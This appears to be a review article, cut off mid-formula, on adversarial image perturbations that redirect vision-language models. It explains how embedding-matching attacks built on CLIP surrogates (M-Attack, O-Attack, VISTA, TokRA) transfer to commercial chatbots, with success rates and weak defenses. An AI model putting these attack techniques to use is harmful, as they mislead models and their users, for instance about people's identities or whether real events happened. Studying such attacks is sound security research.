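# Adversarial vulnerability of vision-language models as evidence about their concepts

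## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what is in dispute

A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rely on such models. When a user uploads a photograph and asks what it shows, the chatbot usually gives a description most people would accept. But researchers have repeatedly shown that an attacker can make the model describe a different scene by altering the photograph so slightly that a person hardly notices. They call the alteration an adversarial perturbation and the altered picture an adversarial example.

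Researchers disagree about what the models' adversarial vulnerability means. Some think the models tell a dog from a boat by features that people do not use, and that their good descriptions of ordinary pictures hide this. Others think models and people have much the same concepts, and that the errors arise because an image contains very many pixel values that an optimizer can adjust at once.

### From pixels to text

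A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, each stored as three numbers between 0 and 255 for red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size in research, contains 150,528 numbers. The model's vision encoder turns these numbers into vectors, usually starting by cutting the grid into square patches. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) showed that a network can treat these patches much as a language model treats words. An image H pixels high and W pixels wide, divided into patches P pixels wide, yields N = HW/P² patches. With P = 16, the 224-pixel picture becomes 196 patches of 768 numbers each. The encoder multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to get a vector, then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position. A stack of layers then updates each patch's vector with information from all the others, so a brown patch next to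 an ear and a tail ends up with a different vector from a brown patch in a ploughed field.

Commercial systems work with patches too. OpenAI's documentation gives a patch size of 32 by 32 pixels, so an image of 1024 by 1024 pixels counts as 1,024 patches for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic counts one visual token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels. A token is the unit that a language model processes, such as a word or part of a word.

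The language model has its own vector space for words, and a projector converts the encoder's vectors to fit into it. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) presented LLaVA, an early open model whose projector was a single matrix. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (Lee, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) used a small network of 50 million parameters to connect an encoder of about 400 million parameters to GLM-5.2, a language model with 743 billion parameters. In Lee and colleagues' notation, the encoder E turns an image x into patch vectors V = E(x), and the projector P turns those into Z = P(V). The language model then receives Z together with the user's question, as if the patches were words, and produces its answer one token at a time. Lee and colleagues trained only the projector. They note that most current models come from training the encoder and the language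 model together.

All information about the picture reaches the language model through these vectors, so an attacker who can change them can change the description without altering the language model. Lee and colleagues also measured how much of the recognition is already complete at that point. A linear classifier applied to the projector's output separated object patches from background patches with a score of 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The language model's 78 layers added at most 0.03. Their language model had never been trained on images, so its share of the recognition may be different in models trained on images and text together.

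### Embeddings and CLIP

An embedding is the vector a model uses to represent an image or a text. The usual way to compare two embeddings a and b is cosine similarity, a·b / (‖a‖‖b‖), which depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Much of the work on adversarial images uses CLIP, a family of public encoders that Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. They collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet and trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. For each batch of N pairs, training raises the cosine similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. With batches of 32,768 pairs, each step includes about a billion false pairings. In effect, the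 model is trained to pick the right caption for each image in the batch and the right image for each caption.

Nobody labels the images by hand in this procedure, but people who post pictures of dogs tend to mention the dogs. The trained model can then be used to classify a photograph by comparing its embedding with those of "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on, and picking the phrase with the highest score. CLIP matched the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, on the ImageNet collection of labeled photographs without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training examples.

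The training objective rewards the right ranking, and the scores can be close. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that a short caption such as "an image of a cat" typically scores only about 0.3 against a matching natural image and about 0.25 against white noise.

### What an attacker may change, and how

An adversarial perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in the image, that an attacker adds to a source image. To keep the result close to the original, no entry of δ may be larger than ε in either direction. This limit is called the perturbation budget. A typical value is 8/255, or eight steps on the scale from 0 to 255. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker may set it anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. This rules out pasting a full-color boat into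 the corner of the picture, but the attacker can still change all 150,528 numbers at once.

Attackers use gradients to choose their changes, because trying changes at random would be hopeless. A gradient lists, for each input number, how much some score would change if that number were raised slightly. A neural network's structure lets a computer calculate the whole list in one pass. Suppose the source image shows a dog on a lawn, and the attacker wants the model to report the content of a target image, which shows a harbor. The score is the cosine similarity between the embedding of the altered dog picture and that of the harbor picture. The program computes the gradient, moves every pixel value a little in the direction that raises the score, pulls back any value that has moved past the allowed limit, and repeats. A person still sees the dog in the resulting image. The aim, as *Beyond Random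 Starts* (2026) describes it, is for the image to resemble the target in the encoders' representation spaces.

Calculating the perturbation requires the network's weights. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, call an attack white-box when the attacker has complete access to the model, and black-box when the attacker can only observe its outputs. Attacks on the leading chatbots are black-box because the companies that make them keep the weights private. The attacker instead computes the perturbation on a surrogate, an accessible model such as a CLIP encoder, and submits the resulting image to the private model. The perturbation transfers if the image misleads the private model too. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used three CLIP encoders as surrogates and reached an average success rate of 77.1% on ten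 leading commercial models.

### The first adversarial examples

Adversarial vulnerability is older than vision-language models. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues studied image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. They searched for the smallest change to a picture that would make a network give a label of their choosing, and succeeded with every image they tried. In one set of examples, photographs that originally had different labels were all labeled "ostrich" after the change.

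More surprisingly, some of the altered images also misled networks with a different number of layers, and even networks trained on a separate set of examples. This was surprising because one would expect a network's exact weak points to be accidents of its training. When Szegedy and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool one small network, the digits misled a second network in 20.3% of cases. Digits altered to fool the second network misled the first in 6.6% of cases. Random noise of a larger average size misled neither network.

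A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation based on simple arithmetic. A linear unit multiplies each of n input values by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker shifts every value by ε, upward where the weight is positive and downward where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The total effect therefore increases with the number of values, even though each value moves by only ε. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out. If the weights are equal in size, its typical effect grows only with the square root of n, which for 150,528 values makes it almost 400 times weaker than the attacker's change. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way, and showed that a single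 step along the sign of the gradient fooled many networks. In their best-known example, such a step made a network classify a panda it had correctly recognized as a "gibbon".

Both sides of the present dispute can start from this paper. It concludes that classifiers are "not learning the true underlying concepts that determine the correct output label". It also attributes their adversarial vulnerability mainly to a property of sums over many inputs, which would affect a classifier whatever its concepts were.

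### Three senses of having a concept

Part of the disagreement is about what "concept" means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives three main accounts, which treat concepts as mental representations, abilities, or abstract objects. Comparing people with models requires something testable, and three tests are available.

In the plainest sense, having a concept means being able to sort things by it. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone who has the concept of a star can say which of Polaris, the sun, Jupiter and the Andromeda galaxy are stars. This ability comes in degrees. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) gives the example of a child who can add positive numbers but makes mistakes when one of them is negative. A model that sorts ordinary photographs as people do has the concept to a high degree in this sense. How far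 adversarial images count against it depends on whether the test should include only images that cameras produce or every image within the perturbation budget.

A stricter test is whether the model relies on the same features as people. A cashier who recognizes a banknote by its portrait and a vending machine that checks its magnetic ink will agree on genuine notes but disagree about a forgery that copies only the portrait. People, however, do not rely on one fixed set of features. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, people categorize using typical cases, remembered examples and small theories about a kind, and the same person uses different ones on different occasions. Children, for instance, insist that an animal born a skunk remains a skunk even if it comes to look like a cat. The test can therefore require some overlap between the model's features and people's, but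 hardly an exact match.

The last test is inference. A person who has no idea what a platypus looks like may still know that it is a mammal. *Rejecting Cognitivism* (2023) uses this example to separate a concept's role in recognition from its role in reasoning. *Meaning without reference in large language models* (2022) builds on the role in reasoning. The word "water" had a place in a network of other concepts before anyone knew its chemical composition, and the paper argues that a language model can acquire such a network from text. Adversarial images seem to leave a model's ability to reason with concepts mostly intact. When Nie and colleagues caused six commercial models to mistakenly report a market scene, the models' descriptions and their answers to specific questions both fitted a market. The models applied the wrong concept to the pixels, but a model can still reason sensibly from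 that mistake.

### Two readings and their predictions

The second test, sameness of features, is where the two main interpretations part.

According to the alien-features reading, the vulnerability shows that models rely on features that people do not use. Training rewards any pattern that helps predict the right caption, whether or not people can perceive it. Some may be non-robust features, meaning that they predict the correct label in the data but a tiny change to the image can reverse them. A perturbation would then add real evidence for the target, in a form that people cannot perceive.

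On the artifact reading, the vulnerability comes from optimization and the geometry of the input, so a vulnerable model could still share human concepts. The arithmetic of Goodfellow and colleagues is one version of this reading. Another is based on superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. A perturbation would then exploit how a network stores the concept of a harbor, and would reveal little about what the network classifies as a harbor in ordinary photographs. Both readings could be true of the same model, since it could use some alien features and also have interference between features.

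The two readings lead to different expectations about transfer. On the alien-features reading, transfer should be common and should depend on the training data, because networks of any design can learn the same patterns from the same data. On the artifact reading, transfer should be harder to achieve, because interference depends on the weights of a particular network. A perturbation should transfer only where networks have similar geometry, or where it pushes the image in a direction that represents the target in all of them. An attacker would have to find such perturbations deliberately, for instance by optimizing against several surrogate models at once.

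If the useful features are alien to people, a magnified perturbation should look meaningless to them, however well it transfers. If the concepts are shared, a perturbation made for one network may still look like noise, but one that works on many networks should begin to show traces of the target. Unreadable perturbations are weak evidence by themselves, because even a simple linear classifier can have them. Goodfellow and colleagues computed the most damaging perturbation for one that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s, and found that people could not readily connect it with either digit.

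Testing people is a more direct check. People who do not use the model's features should react to a perturbed image as they would to the same amount of random noise. If the perturbation pushes toward a concept that people share with the model, they might lean slightly toward the target when forced to choose, even if they notice no change. On the artifact reading, people need not show this effect, because interference inside one network need not affect human perception. A clear positive result would therefore be more informative than a null one.

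Adversarial training, in which a model learns from perturbed images so that small changes affect its output less, should also have different effects. If it removes alien features, the model should lose some accuracy on ordinary images, because those features were predictive, and should rely on features closer to those people use. If it mainly reduces interference, the features behind ordinary judgments should change little. An early experiment by Goodfellow and colleagues shows how hard it is to distinguish these possibilities. Adversarial training cut a digit classifier's error rate on perturbed images from 89.4% to 17.9% and slightly reduced its error on ordinary digits. The network's weights also became more localized and easier to interpret, which could mean that it had learned new features or that the old ones had become less noisy.

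## How small pixel changes redirect frontier models

Nearly all current attacks on private models use the surrogate method. They usually alter a picture so that several public encoders give it an embedding close to that of a target image. In 2026 tests with a budget of 16/255, the best attacks redirected most commercial models more than half the time, though the exact rates depend heavily on what researchers count as a success.

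### The common objective

Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, state the objective in its plainest form. Let x be the source image, t the target image, and f₁ to f_K the surrogate encoders, each of which turns an image into one embedding. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes

S(δ) = cos(f₁(x + δ), f₁(t)) + … + cos(f_K(x + δ), f_K(t))

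as large as possible, while no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. Here cos stands for cosine similarity, so S would equal K if every surrogate embedded the altered image in exactly the target's direction.

This formula does not include the private model, so the attack succeeds only if it transfers to that model. It also includes no question or answer. The attacker chooses only an embedding to imitate, and the private model generates its own wording from its encoder's output, so one altered image can mislead it on many different questions. The formula does not require the perturbation to look like the target, so any resemblance is evidence about the encoders.

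The target can also be a phrase, because CLIP embeds texts and images in the same space. Zhang and colleagues altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events to bring their embeddings closer to that of the phrase "fake news", then asked six models whether the events were real. The models called them fake in 37.5% to 100% of trials.

### From AttackVLM to O-Attack

The approach dates from 2023, when AttackVLM used CLIP and BLIP, a similar family of public models, as surrogates. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) recount in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* that AttackVLM showed imitating a target image works better than imitating a target caption. AttackVLM almost never succeeds against current commercial models. M-Attack (2025) changed the method by comparing random crops of the source with crops of the target, which directs the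 optimization toward meaningful details, and by combining several surrogates with different patch sizes. It succeeded on more than 90% of images against GPT-4o. O-Attack, which Nie and colleagues presented in September 2026, kept the crops and the combined surrogates but changed what the attacker compares inside each surrogate.

Zhao and colleagues found a weakness in M-Attack. The gradients from two successive crops had a cosine similarity close to zero, even though the crops shared many pixels. The researchers attribute this partly to the patch grid, because a shift of a few pixels changes which pixels fall into each patch and therefore changes the gradient. M-Attack's random crops of the target made the problem worse by changing the objective at every step. Their version, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients from ten crops of the source and varies the target only mildly. This raised the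 similarity between successive gradients to about 0.2, and success rates rose too.

Earlier attacks compared images only at the encoder's final output, where CLIP's training aligns pictures with captions. Nie and colleagues found that pictures and captions already line up across a block of late layers, sometimes better than at the last one. O-Attack therefore averages the similarity over these late layers. Its score also rises when the altered image moves toward a caption of the target and away from a caption of the source. At each step, O-Attack applies dropout, which switches off a random part of each surrogate's internal signals, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one exact state of the network.

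O-Attack also penalizes variation in similarity across all surrogates and random views. It maximizes μ − λσ², where μ is the average similarity, σ² is the variance, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Suppose one perturbation scores 0.9 on one surrogate and 0.1 on another, while a second scores 0.5 on both. The averages are equal, but the variances are 0.16 and 0, so the second gives a higher value of μ − λσ². A perturbation that scores similarly across surrogates should be more likely to work on an encoder the attacker has never seen. Nie and colleagues prove a lower bound on the private model's score, but only if that model behaves roughly like some reweighted mixture of the surrogates, which they do not claim is true of every model.

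Using the same three surrogates, M-Attack succeeded on 39.7% of images across six commercial models and O-Attack on 81.4%. O-Attack's rate fell to 71.2% without dropout and to 64.2% without the captions. With a single CLIP encoder as the surrogate, it still reached 60.0%. That is surprisingly high on the artifact reading, under which one would expect an attacker to need several networks to find a perturbation that transfers. But dropout turns one network into many slightly different ones, so the result doesn't clearly contradict that reading.

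### What O-Attack achieves on commercial models

The average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models comes from a test with 1,000 source photographs and 1,000 targets drawn at random from COCO, a public collection of everyday scenes. Each pixel value could change by at most 16/255, or about 6% of its full range. Zhao and colleagues report that people looking for alterations miss more than half of the images altered within this limit. The success rate was 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the lowest of the ten was 62.3%, on Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5. On fourteen other widely used models the average was 81.7%, although the rate was only about half on ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite.

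Nie and colleagues drew the targets at random, so the source and target images are usually unrelated. In one example, they altered a photograph of an ostrich, using a picture of people riding an elephant as the target. All 19 models whose answers they print described people on an elephant. The answers differed on minor details, such as whether a river or a wooden platform was nearby.

Success depends strongly on the perturbation budget. On six of the commercial models, O-Attack succeeded on 47.7% of images at 8/255, 67.3% at 12/255 and 81.4% at 16/255. The models also differed more at 8/255 than at the larger budgets, with success rates ranging from 25% on Kimi K2.5 to 59% on Qwen 3.5.

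Nie and colleagues also asked the six models specific questions about the source images, using a standard question-answering dataset. With partial credit, the models scored an average of 60.7% on the unaltered images and 16.1% on the altered ones. Nobody had optimized the perturbations for these questions, so the drop shows that the effect extends beyond requests for a description. But accuracy doesn't show whether the perturbations redirected a model to the target or merely confused it, since either could produce wrong answers about the source.

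### Newer models

Zhao and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026 and later revised it to cover newer models. At 16/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 60% of images against GPT-6 Astra, 61% against GPT-6.1 Sol, 95% against Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% against Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures come from 100 image pairs and use a looser success criterion than Nie and colleagues did. A test on 1,000 pairs, which left out Claude, gave somewhat lower rates: 53% on GPT-6 Astra, 52% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash.

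OpenAI's newer models seem harder to redirect. M-Attack-V2 had earlier succeeded on every image in a test against GPT-5 at low reasoning effort. Anthropic's models appear to have become easier to redirect, with the attack's success rate rising from 67% on Claude 3.7 to 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. Zhao and colleagues used different language models to score the older and newer results, so small differences mean little, but a change of 30 or 40 points is probably real. Models do not seem to become steadily more robust as they become more capable.

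The lower rates on OpenAI's models rose to 73% on GPT-6 Astra and 75% on GPT-6.1 Sol when Zhao and colleagues added two public models from outside the CLIP family to their surrogates. Smaller budgets lower the rate sharply. With the original surrogates, the rate on GPT-6 Astra was 44% at 8/255 and 13% at 4/255.

Another way to improve transfer is to choose where in the picture to concentrate the changes. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, October 2026) introduced an attack called VISTA, which covers parts of the source image with gray squares, queries a vision-language model about each version, and records which squares change the answers most. The optimization on the surrogates then concentrates on those regions. When VISTA queried the attacked model to find the regions, it succeeded on 97% of images against GPT-5, 85% against Gemini 3.5 Flash and 70% against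 Claude Sonnet 4.6. When it used an open model instead, without querying the attacked model beforehand, the rates were only four to six points lower. So the regions that most affect one model's answers are a fairly good guide to those that affect another's.

### Old techniques at a smaller budget

All these attacks came from several years of refinement. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested how much an attacker could do without it. In May 2026 they reported results using a standard optimizer and a combination of public CLIP encoders, an approach that dates from 2016. Most of their tests used a budget of 8/255.

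Zhang and colleagues' most systematic test used portraits of ten public figures. They made nine altered copies of each portrait, each meant to be identified as a different one of the other nine people, and asked four models to name the person in each of the 90 images. The models failed to name the real person in 84% to 96% of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the intended wrong name in 22% of cases, Llama 4 Maverick in 36%, Qwen 3.6 Plus in 49% and Grok 4.2 in 54%. The test left out GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which refuse to identify people in pictures.

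A name is either right or wrong, so these figures do not depend on a judgment about how similar two descriptions are. They also show that making a model fail to identify the real person is much easier than making it name a particular other person, a difference that a single success rate can hide. Success also varied with attributes that the two people shared, such as gender and race, which suggests that some pairs of people are closer together than others in the models' representations.

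Small pixel changes can also affect systems other than chatbots. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of Donald Trump so that models would identify it as Elon Musk, and Google's reverse image search returned results about Musk.

Pictures with prominent text were harder to attack. Zhang and colleagues raised the perturbation budget to 32/255 to make Grok 4.2 mistake a box of Tylenol, a common painkiller, for an acne drug. They suspect that the models' ability to read printed words counteracts the perturbation. If so, some visual evidence for an object's identity is harder to override than the rest, and a perturbation that changes what an object seems to be may leave legible letters in place.

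### More reasoning, and changes to the image

Many current models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often set how much. Nie and colleagues tested whether more reasoning protects models from attack, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, and found no consistent benefit. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images when the model answered directly and on 70% at high effort, a difference too small to show that reasoning makes the model more vulnerable. In one case, the model resisted the attack without reasoning but described the target when it reasoned.

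In other tests, attacks also succeeded nearly as often when the model reasoned more. Zhao and colleagues found that M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100%, 96% and 99% of images against GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy found that VISTA succeeded on 64% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6 in its normal mode and 60% with extended thinking.

This is probably because reasoning starts from the vectors the encoder has already produced. If those vectors represent a harbor, further reasoning will mostly be about a harbor. OpenAI's o3 can zoom in on parts of a picture while it reasons, yet M-Attack-V2 succeeded against it on 98% of images. In one example described by Zhao and colleagues, o3 flagged the central area as uncertain and enlarged it, but still gave an answer close to the target.

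Processing the picture before it reaches the encoder can be a stronger defense. Zhao and colleagues tried two methods on older models. JPEG compression only lowered the attack's success rate against GPT-4o from 99% to 97%. The other method, diffusion purification, adds noise to the picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. Mild purification cut the rate to 72%, and strong purification cut it to 7%. Strong purification comes close to generating a new picture, so it may also destroy detail that an honest user needs. The result suggests that the perturbation depends on a fine pattern of pixel values, which a generator trained on ordinary pictures tends not to restore.

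### What counts as a success

To decide whether an attack succeeded, Nie and colleagues have the attacked model describe both the altered image and the target image. Another language model then compares the two descriptions and gives a score from 0 to 1, with any score above 0.5 counting as a success. Under the scoring instructions, 0.5 to 0.7 means "same subject but different perspectives or missing details", and extra information should not lower the score unless it contradicts the other description. A success therefore means that the model reported the target's main subject, but it may also have mentioned things from the source.

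Zhao and colleagues and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy set the bar at 0.3. Nie and colleagues' scoring instructions reserve scores between 0.3 and 0.5 for descriptions that share a general theme but differ otherwise. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy report how VISTA's success rates change as the bar rises:

| Score needed for success | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
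| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |
| 0.8 | 28% | 29% | 7% |

People seem to draw the line at about the lower bar, 0.3, when deciding whether a response matches the target. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked three people to judge 300 responses without seeing the scores, and the majority agreed with the 0.3 rule in 93.7% of cases. But a response can match the target by this standard and still miss much of it. Zhao and colleagues also checked the responses for keywords that people had chosen for each target. GPT-6 Astra's responses contained all the keywords in only 20% of cases, while 60% counted as successes by similarity. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figures were 48% and 97%.

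An attack's reported success rate can vary widely between papers, even when the success criterion can't explain the gap. M-Attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 42.8% of images in Nie and colleagues' tests and on 9% in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's, even though Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used the looser criterion. The two groups used different surrogates and sampled their own image pairs, and either difference might matter. Comparisons between attacks are therefore much safer within one paper than across papers.

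### A stricter test with full access

Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, set a much stricter criterion. They ask the model four questions about the altered image, each in a new conversation. An attack succeeds only if the model names the target as the main object, answers yes when asked whether the target is present, and no when asked whether the source is present. The remaining question asks for a one-sentence description and does not count toward the result.

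Their attack, TokRA, is white-box. They computed the perturbations directly on Qwen3-VL, an open vision-language model, and did not try to transfer them to other models. TokRA also imitates the target in more detail than the attacks on private models do. It compares all the visual vectors that the language model receives, position by position, rather than one embedding for the whole picture. For example, the vector for the top left of the altered image should match the vector for the top left of the target. The attack maximizes the average cosine similarity over all positions.

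On 469 pairs of images, TokRA met the strict criterion in 38.2% of cases at 4/255 and in 72% at 16/255. By the looser measure, the model confirmed that the target was present in 80.6% of cases at 4/255, more than twice the strict rate. In many of the cases that failed the strict criterion, the model reported the target but did not name it as the main object, or still acknowledged the source.

Even smaller changes worked on videos. At a budget of 1/255, where each pixel value may rise or fall by a single step or stay the same, TokRA met the strict criterion on 35.9% of 128 pairs of videos, and the model confirmed the target in 70.3%. Having more pixel values to change does not seem to explain why videos were easier to attack, since the success rate at 2/255 varied by less than eight percentage points when Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar changed the number of frames per second from 0.5 to 4. The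 images and videos came from different collections, which could account for part of the gap. The researchers also fed the altered frames straight to the model, without the compression that videos usually undergo online.

For comparison, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar tried an attack that optimizes the answer instead of the visual vectors, such as making the model reply "cat" when asked for the main object. This attack did well on the question it was optimized for and when the model was asked whether a cat was present. It did poorly when the model had to describe the picture freely or deny that the source object was present, and its strict success rate stayed at about 24% as the limit on pixel changes rose from 4/255 to 16/255. Forcing an answer is therefore different from changing what the model reports in general, which seems to require changing the visual vectors themselves.

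TokRA also helps to interpret the budgets in the attacks on private models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 use 8/255 or 16/255 partly because the perturbation has to work on an unknown encoder. With full access to Qwen3-VL, 4/255 is enough to replace the source completely in more than a third of cases, so a very small pixel change can make the model identify many ordinary pictures as something else. Qwen2.5-VL, an older model with a different encoder, gave similar results, with a strict success rate of 33.0% at 4/255. On LLaVA-1.5, another open model, the optimization did not converge within the 500 steps that Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar allowed, so they report no rate for it.

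## Why the same altered image misleads different models

If a perturbation transfers from public CLIP encoders to a private model, the encoders and the model must respond to pixels in similar ways, even though different companies trained them. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) works out what kind of similarity an attack needs in order to transfer. It considers two networks that give the same output for every input but represent the input differently inside. A change to the input harms both networks equally, while a change to one network's internal representation usually has little effect when applied to the other's.

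### Same function, different representations

Let φ(x) be a network's internal representation of an input x, a vector of H numbers. The network's output is the weighted sum w·φ(x), where the vector w, the readout, sets how much each internal number counts. A second network represents the same input as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and has the readout Qᵀw. Its output is

(Qᵀw)·(Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w·QQ⁻¹φ(x) = w·φ(x),

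the same as the first network's. This holds for every input, including an altered input x + δ, so any change to the input has exactly the same effect on both networks.

Now suppose the attacker adds a vector d directly to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by w·d, and the second's changes by

(Qᵀw)·d = w·Qd.

These two changes are equal for every d only if wᵀQ = wᵀ, which means Q preserves the readout direction. For example, if each network has two internal numbers, w = (1, 0), and Q turns every vector by 90 degrees, then adding d = (1, 0) raises the first network's output by 1. But Qd = (0, 1), so w·Qd = 0 and the second network's output stays the same.

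Gupta and colleagues also calculate how much of an internal attack carries over if Q is a random rotation or reflection. Among changes of a given length, the most damaging one for the first network points along w. The transfer ratio R, the effect on the second network divided by the effect on the first, is then

R = w·Qw / ‖w‖²,

which is the cosine of the angle between w and Qw. Since Qw points in a random direction, R behaves like one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. It is negative as often as it is positive, and its average size is about √(2/(πH)). For H = 1,024 this comes to √(2/3,217), or about 0.025. The second network's output therefore moves by about 2.5% as much as the first's on average, and half the time it moves the opposite way.

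This average falls slowly as H grows, since quadrupling H only halves it. The chance of strong transfer falls much faster, because the probability that |R| ≥ t is at most 2·exp(−(H − 1)t²/2). With H = 1,024, the chance that at least a tenth of the effect carries over, in either direction, is at most about 1.2%. The chance that at least half carries over is less than one in 10⁵⁵.

The result about input changes is true by assumption, because networks that agree on every input must also agree on altered ones. Separately trained networks mostly agree on ordinary photographs, but that doesn't guarantee they will agree on altered ones. Gupta and colleagues expect them to, reasoning that similar data and training objectives produce similar functions from input to output, though they acknowledge that real networks may differ by more than a rotation. Experiments are needed to show how far the similarity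 extends beyond real photographs.

### A test on ten classifiers

To test the idea, Gupta and colleagues trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. All ten used the ResNet18 design and reached about 95% accuracy. They differed only in the random seed used for training. The researchers took 20 images from one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make a classifier put them in a different, chosen class. They optimized the perturbation against one, three, five or seven of the classifiers, then tested it on classifiers they had not used.

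Pixel perturbations worked about as well on the new networks as on the original ones, or slightly less well. Perturbations of an internal layer worked on the networks they were optimized for and mostly failed on the others. Those at layer 1 occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks' representations have not diverged much that early. Making the perturbation larger or optimizing it on more networks did not improve transfer.

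The result fits the theorem, although ten networks with the same design and training data are an easy case for pixel attacks. The budgets were also loose, ranging from 0.25 to 1, whereas 8/255 is about 0.03 on the usual pixel scale from 0 to 1. The result still counts against the simplest version of the artifact reading. If a perturbation exploited accidents of one network's weights, it should have failed on networks trained from other random seeds, unless networks trained on the same data overlap their features in similar ways.

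### Changing the content and forcing the output

Perturbations that change what a picture seems to show transfer widely between vision-language models. But *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found that images optimized to force a particular kind of output transferred little or not at all across more than 40 open models, except between highly similar ones. Both kinds of attack change pixels, so the theorem seems to predict the same result for both.

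Gupta and colleagues offer an explanation for adapter-based models, in which a projector connects an existing vision encoder to an existing language model. They argue that text is the real input to such a system, and that an image acts more like a change to the language model's internal state. They compared the vectors that several models produced for 100 small photographs. Just after the projector, no two models had similar vectors, but by the last layer of the language model, systems built on the same language model had highly similar ones. Perturbations also transferred when the researchers computed them directly on the projector's output, bypassing the encoder. The obstacle to transfer therefore seems to lie in the projector, which each system learns separately.

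Embedding matching does transfer between networks, however, so not every altered image acts like an internal perturbation, which doesn't. The algebra of the theorem suggests why. Suppose an attacker alters a dog picture x until φ(x + δ) is almost equal to φ(t), the first network's representation of a harbor picture t. The second network represents the altered picture as Q⁻¹φ(x + δ), which is then almost equal to Q⁻¹φ(t), its own representation of the harbor. If Q is a rotation, the cosine similarity between the altered picture and the target is exactly the same in both networks. The attack can therefore transfer even if the networks use different coordinates, because each has its own vector for the harbor and the rest of each model has already learned to describe that vector correctly.

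An image altered to force a particular output must produce a vector that makes one language model, receiving it through one particular projector, generate the chosen words. That vector need not resemble the vector of any real photograph, so there is little reason to expect another model to respond to the image in the same way.

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that some altered images do transfer between vision-language models. These attacks tend to make meaningful changes to the picture, require less specific behavior, or aim at a particular target instead of working for every request. They don't know which difference matters most. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich likewise find that misrecognition transfers consistently, while images that carry instructions or are meant to override a model's rules transfer unreliably.

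The comparison with internal perturbations therefore seems right for images whose effect depends on a particular projector and language model, but it does not fit embedding matching well. The algebra also does not explain why a perturbation that moves a CLIP encoder's output toward its harbor vector moves an unknown encoder's output toward its own harbor vector, because real encoders are not rotated copies of one another.

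### Low-level patterns or high-level meaning

Zhang and colleagues explain transfer in two different ways. When discussing earlier research, they attribute it to "low-level perceptual representations shared across architectures", presumably something like edges and textures. Later in the paper, they say that the perturbations operate at the level of semantic concepts, and predict that these perturbations will transfer to any model whose visual representation is sufficiently aligned with CLIP's.

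One of their examples favors the second answer. They showed Claude Opus 4.6 an AI-generated picture of a woman next to a copy they had altered toward a picture of a man. Claude described two people of different genders. When the researchers asked which picture someone had manipulated, it correctly chose the altered one because of its visible noise. Grok 4.2 and ChatGPT made the same mistake and also spotted the altered picture. The models could detect the low-level pattern and still misread the person, although this is only one pair of pictures.

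Nie and colleagues also point to high-level representations. Their evidence comes from centered kernel alignment, a measure of how similarly two models arrange the same set of pictures. For each model, one makes a table of how similar its vectors are for every pair of pictures, after subtracting the average vector. The measure then compares the two tables. If both models place a harbor near a beach and far from a kitchen, and agree in this way about most other pictures, the score is high. Let X and Y hold the two models' centered vectors, with one row for each picture. The score is

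‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

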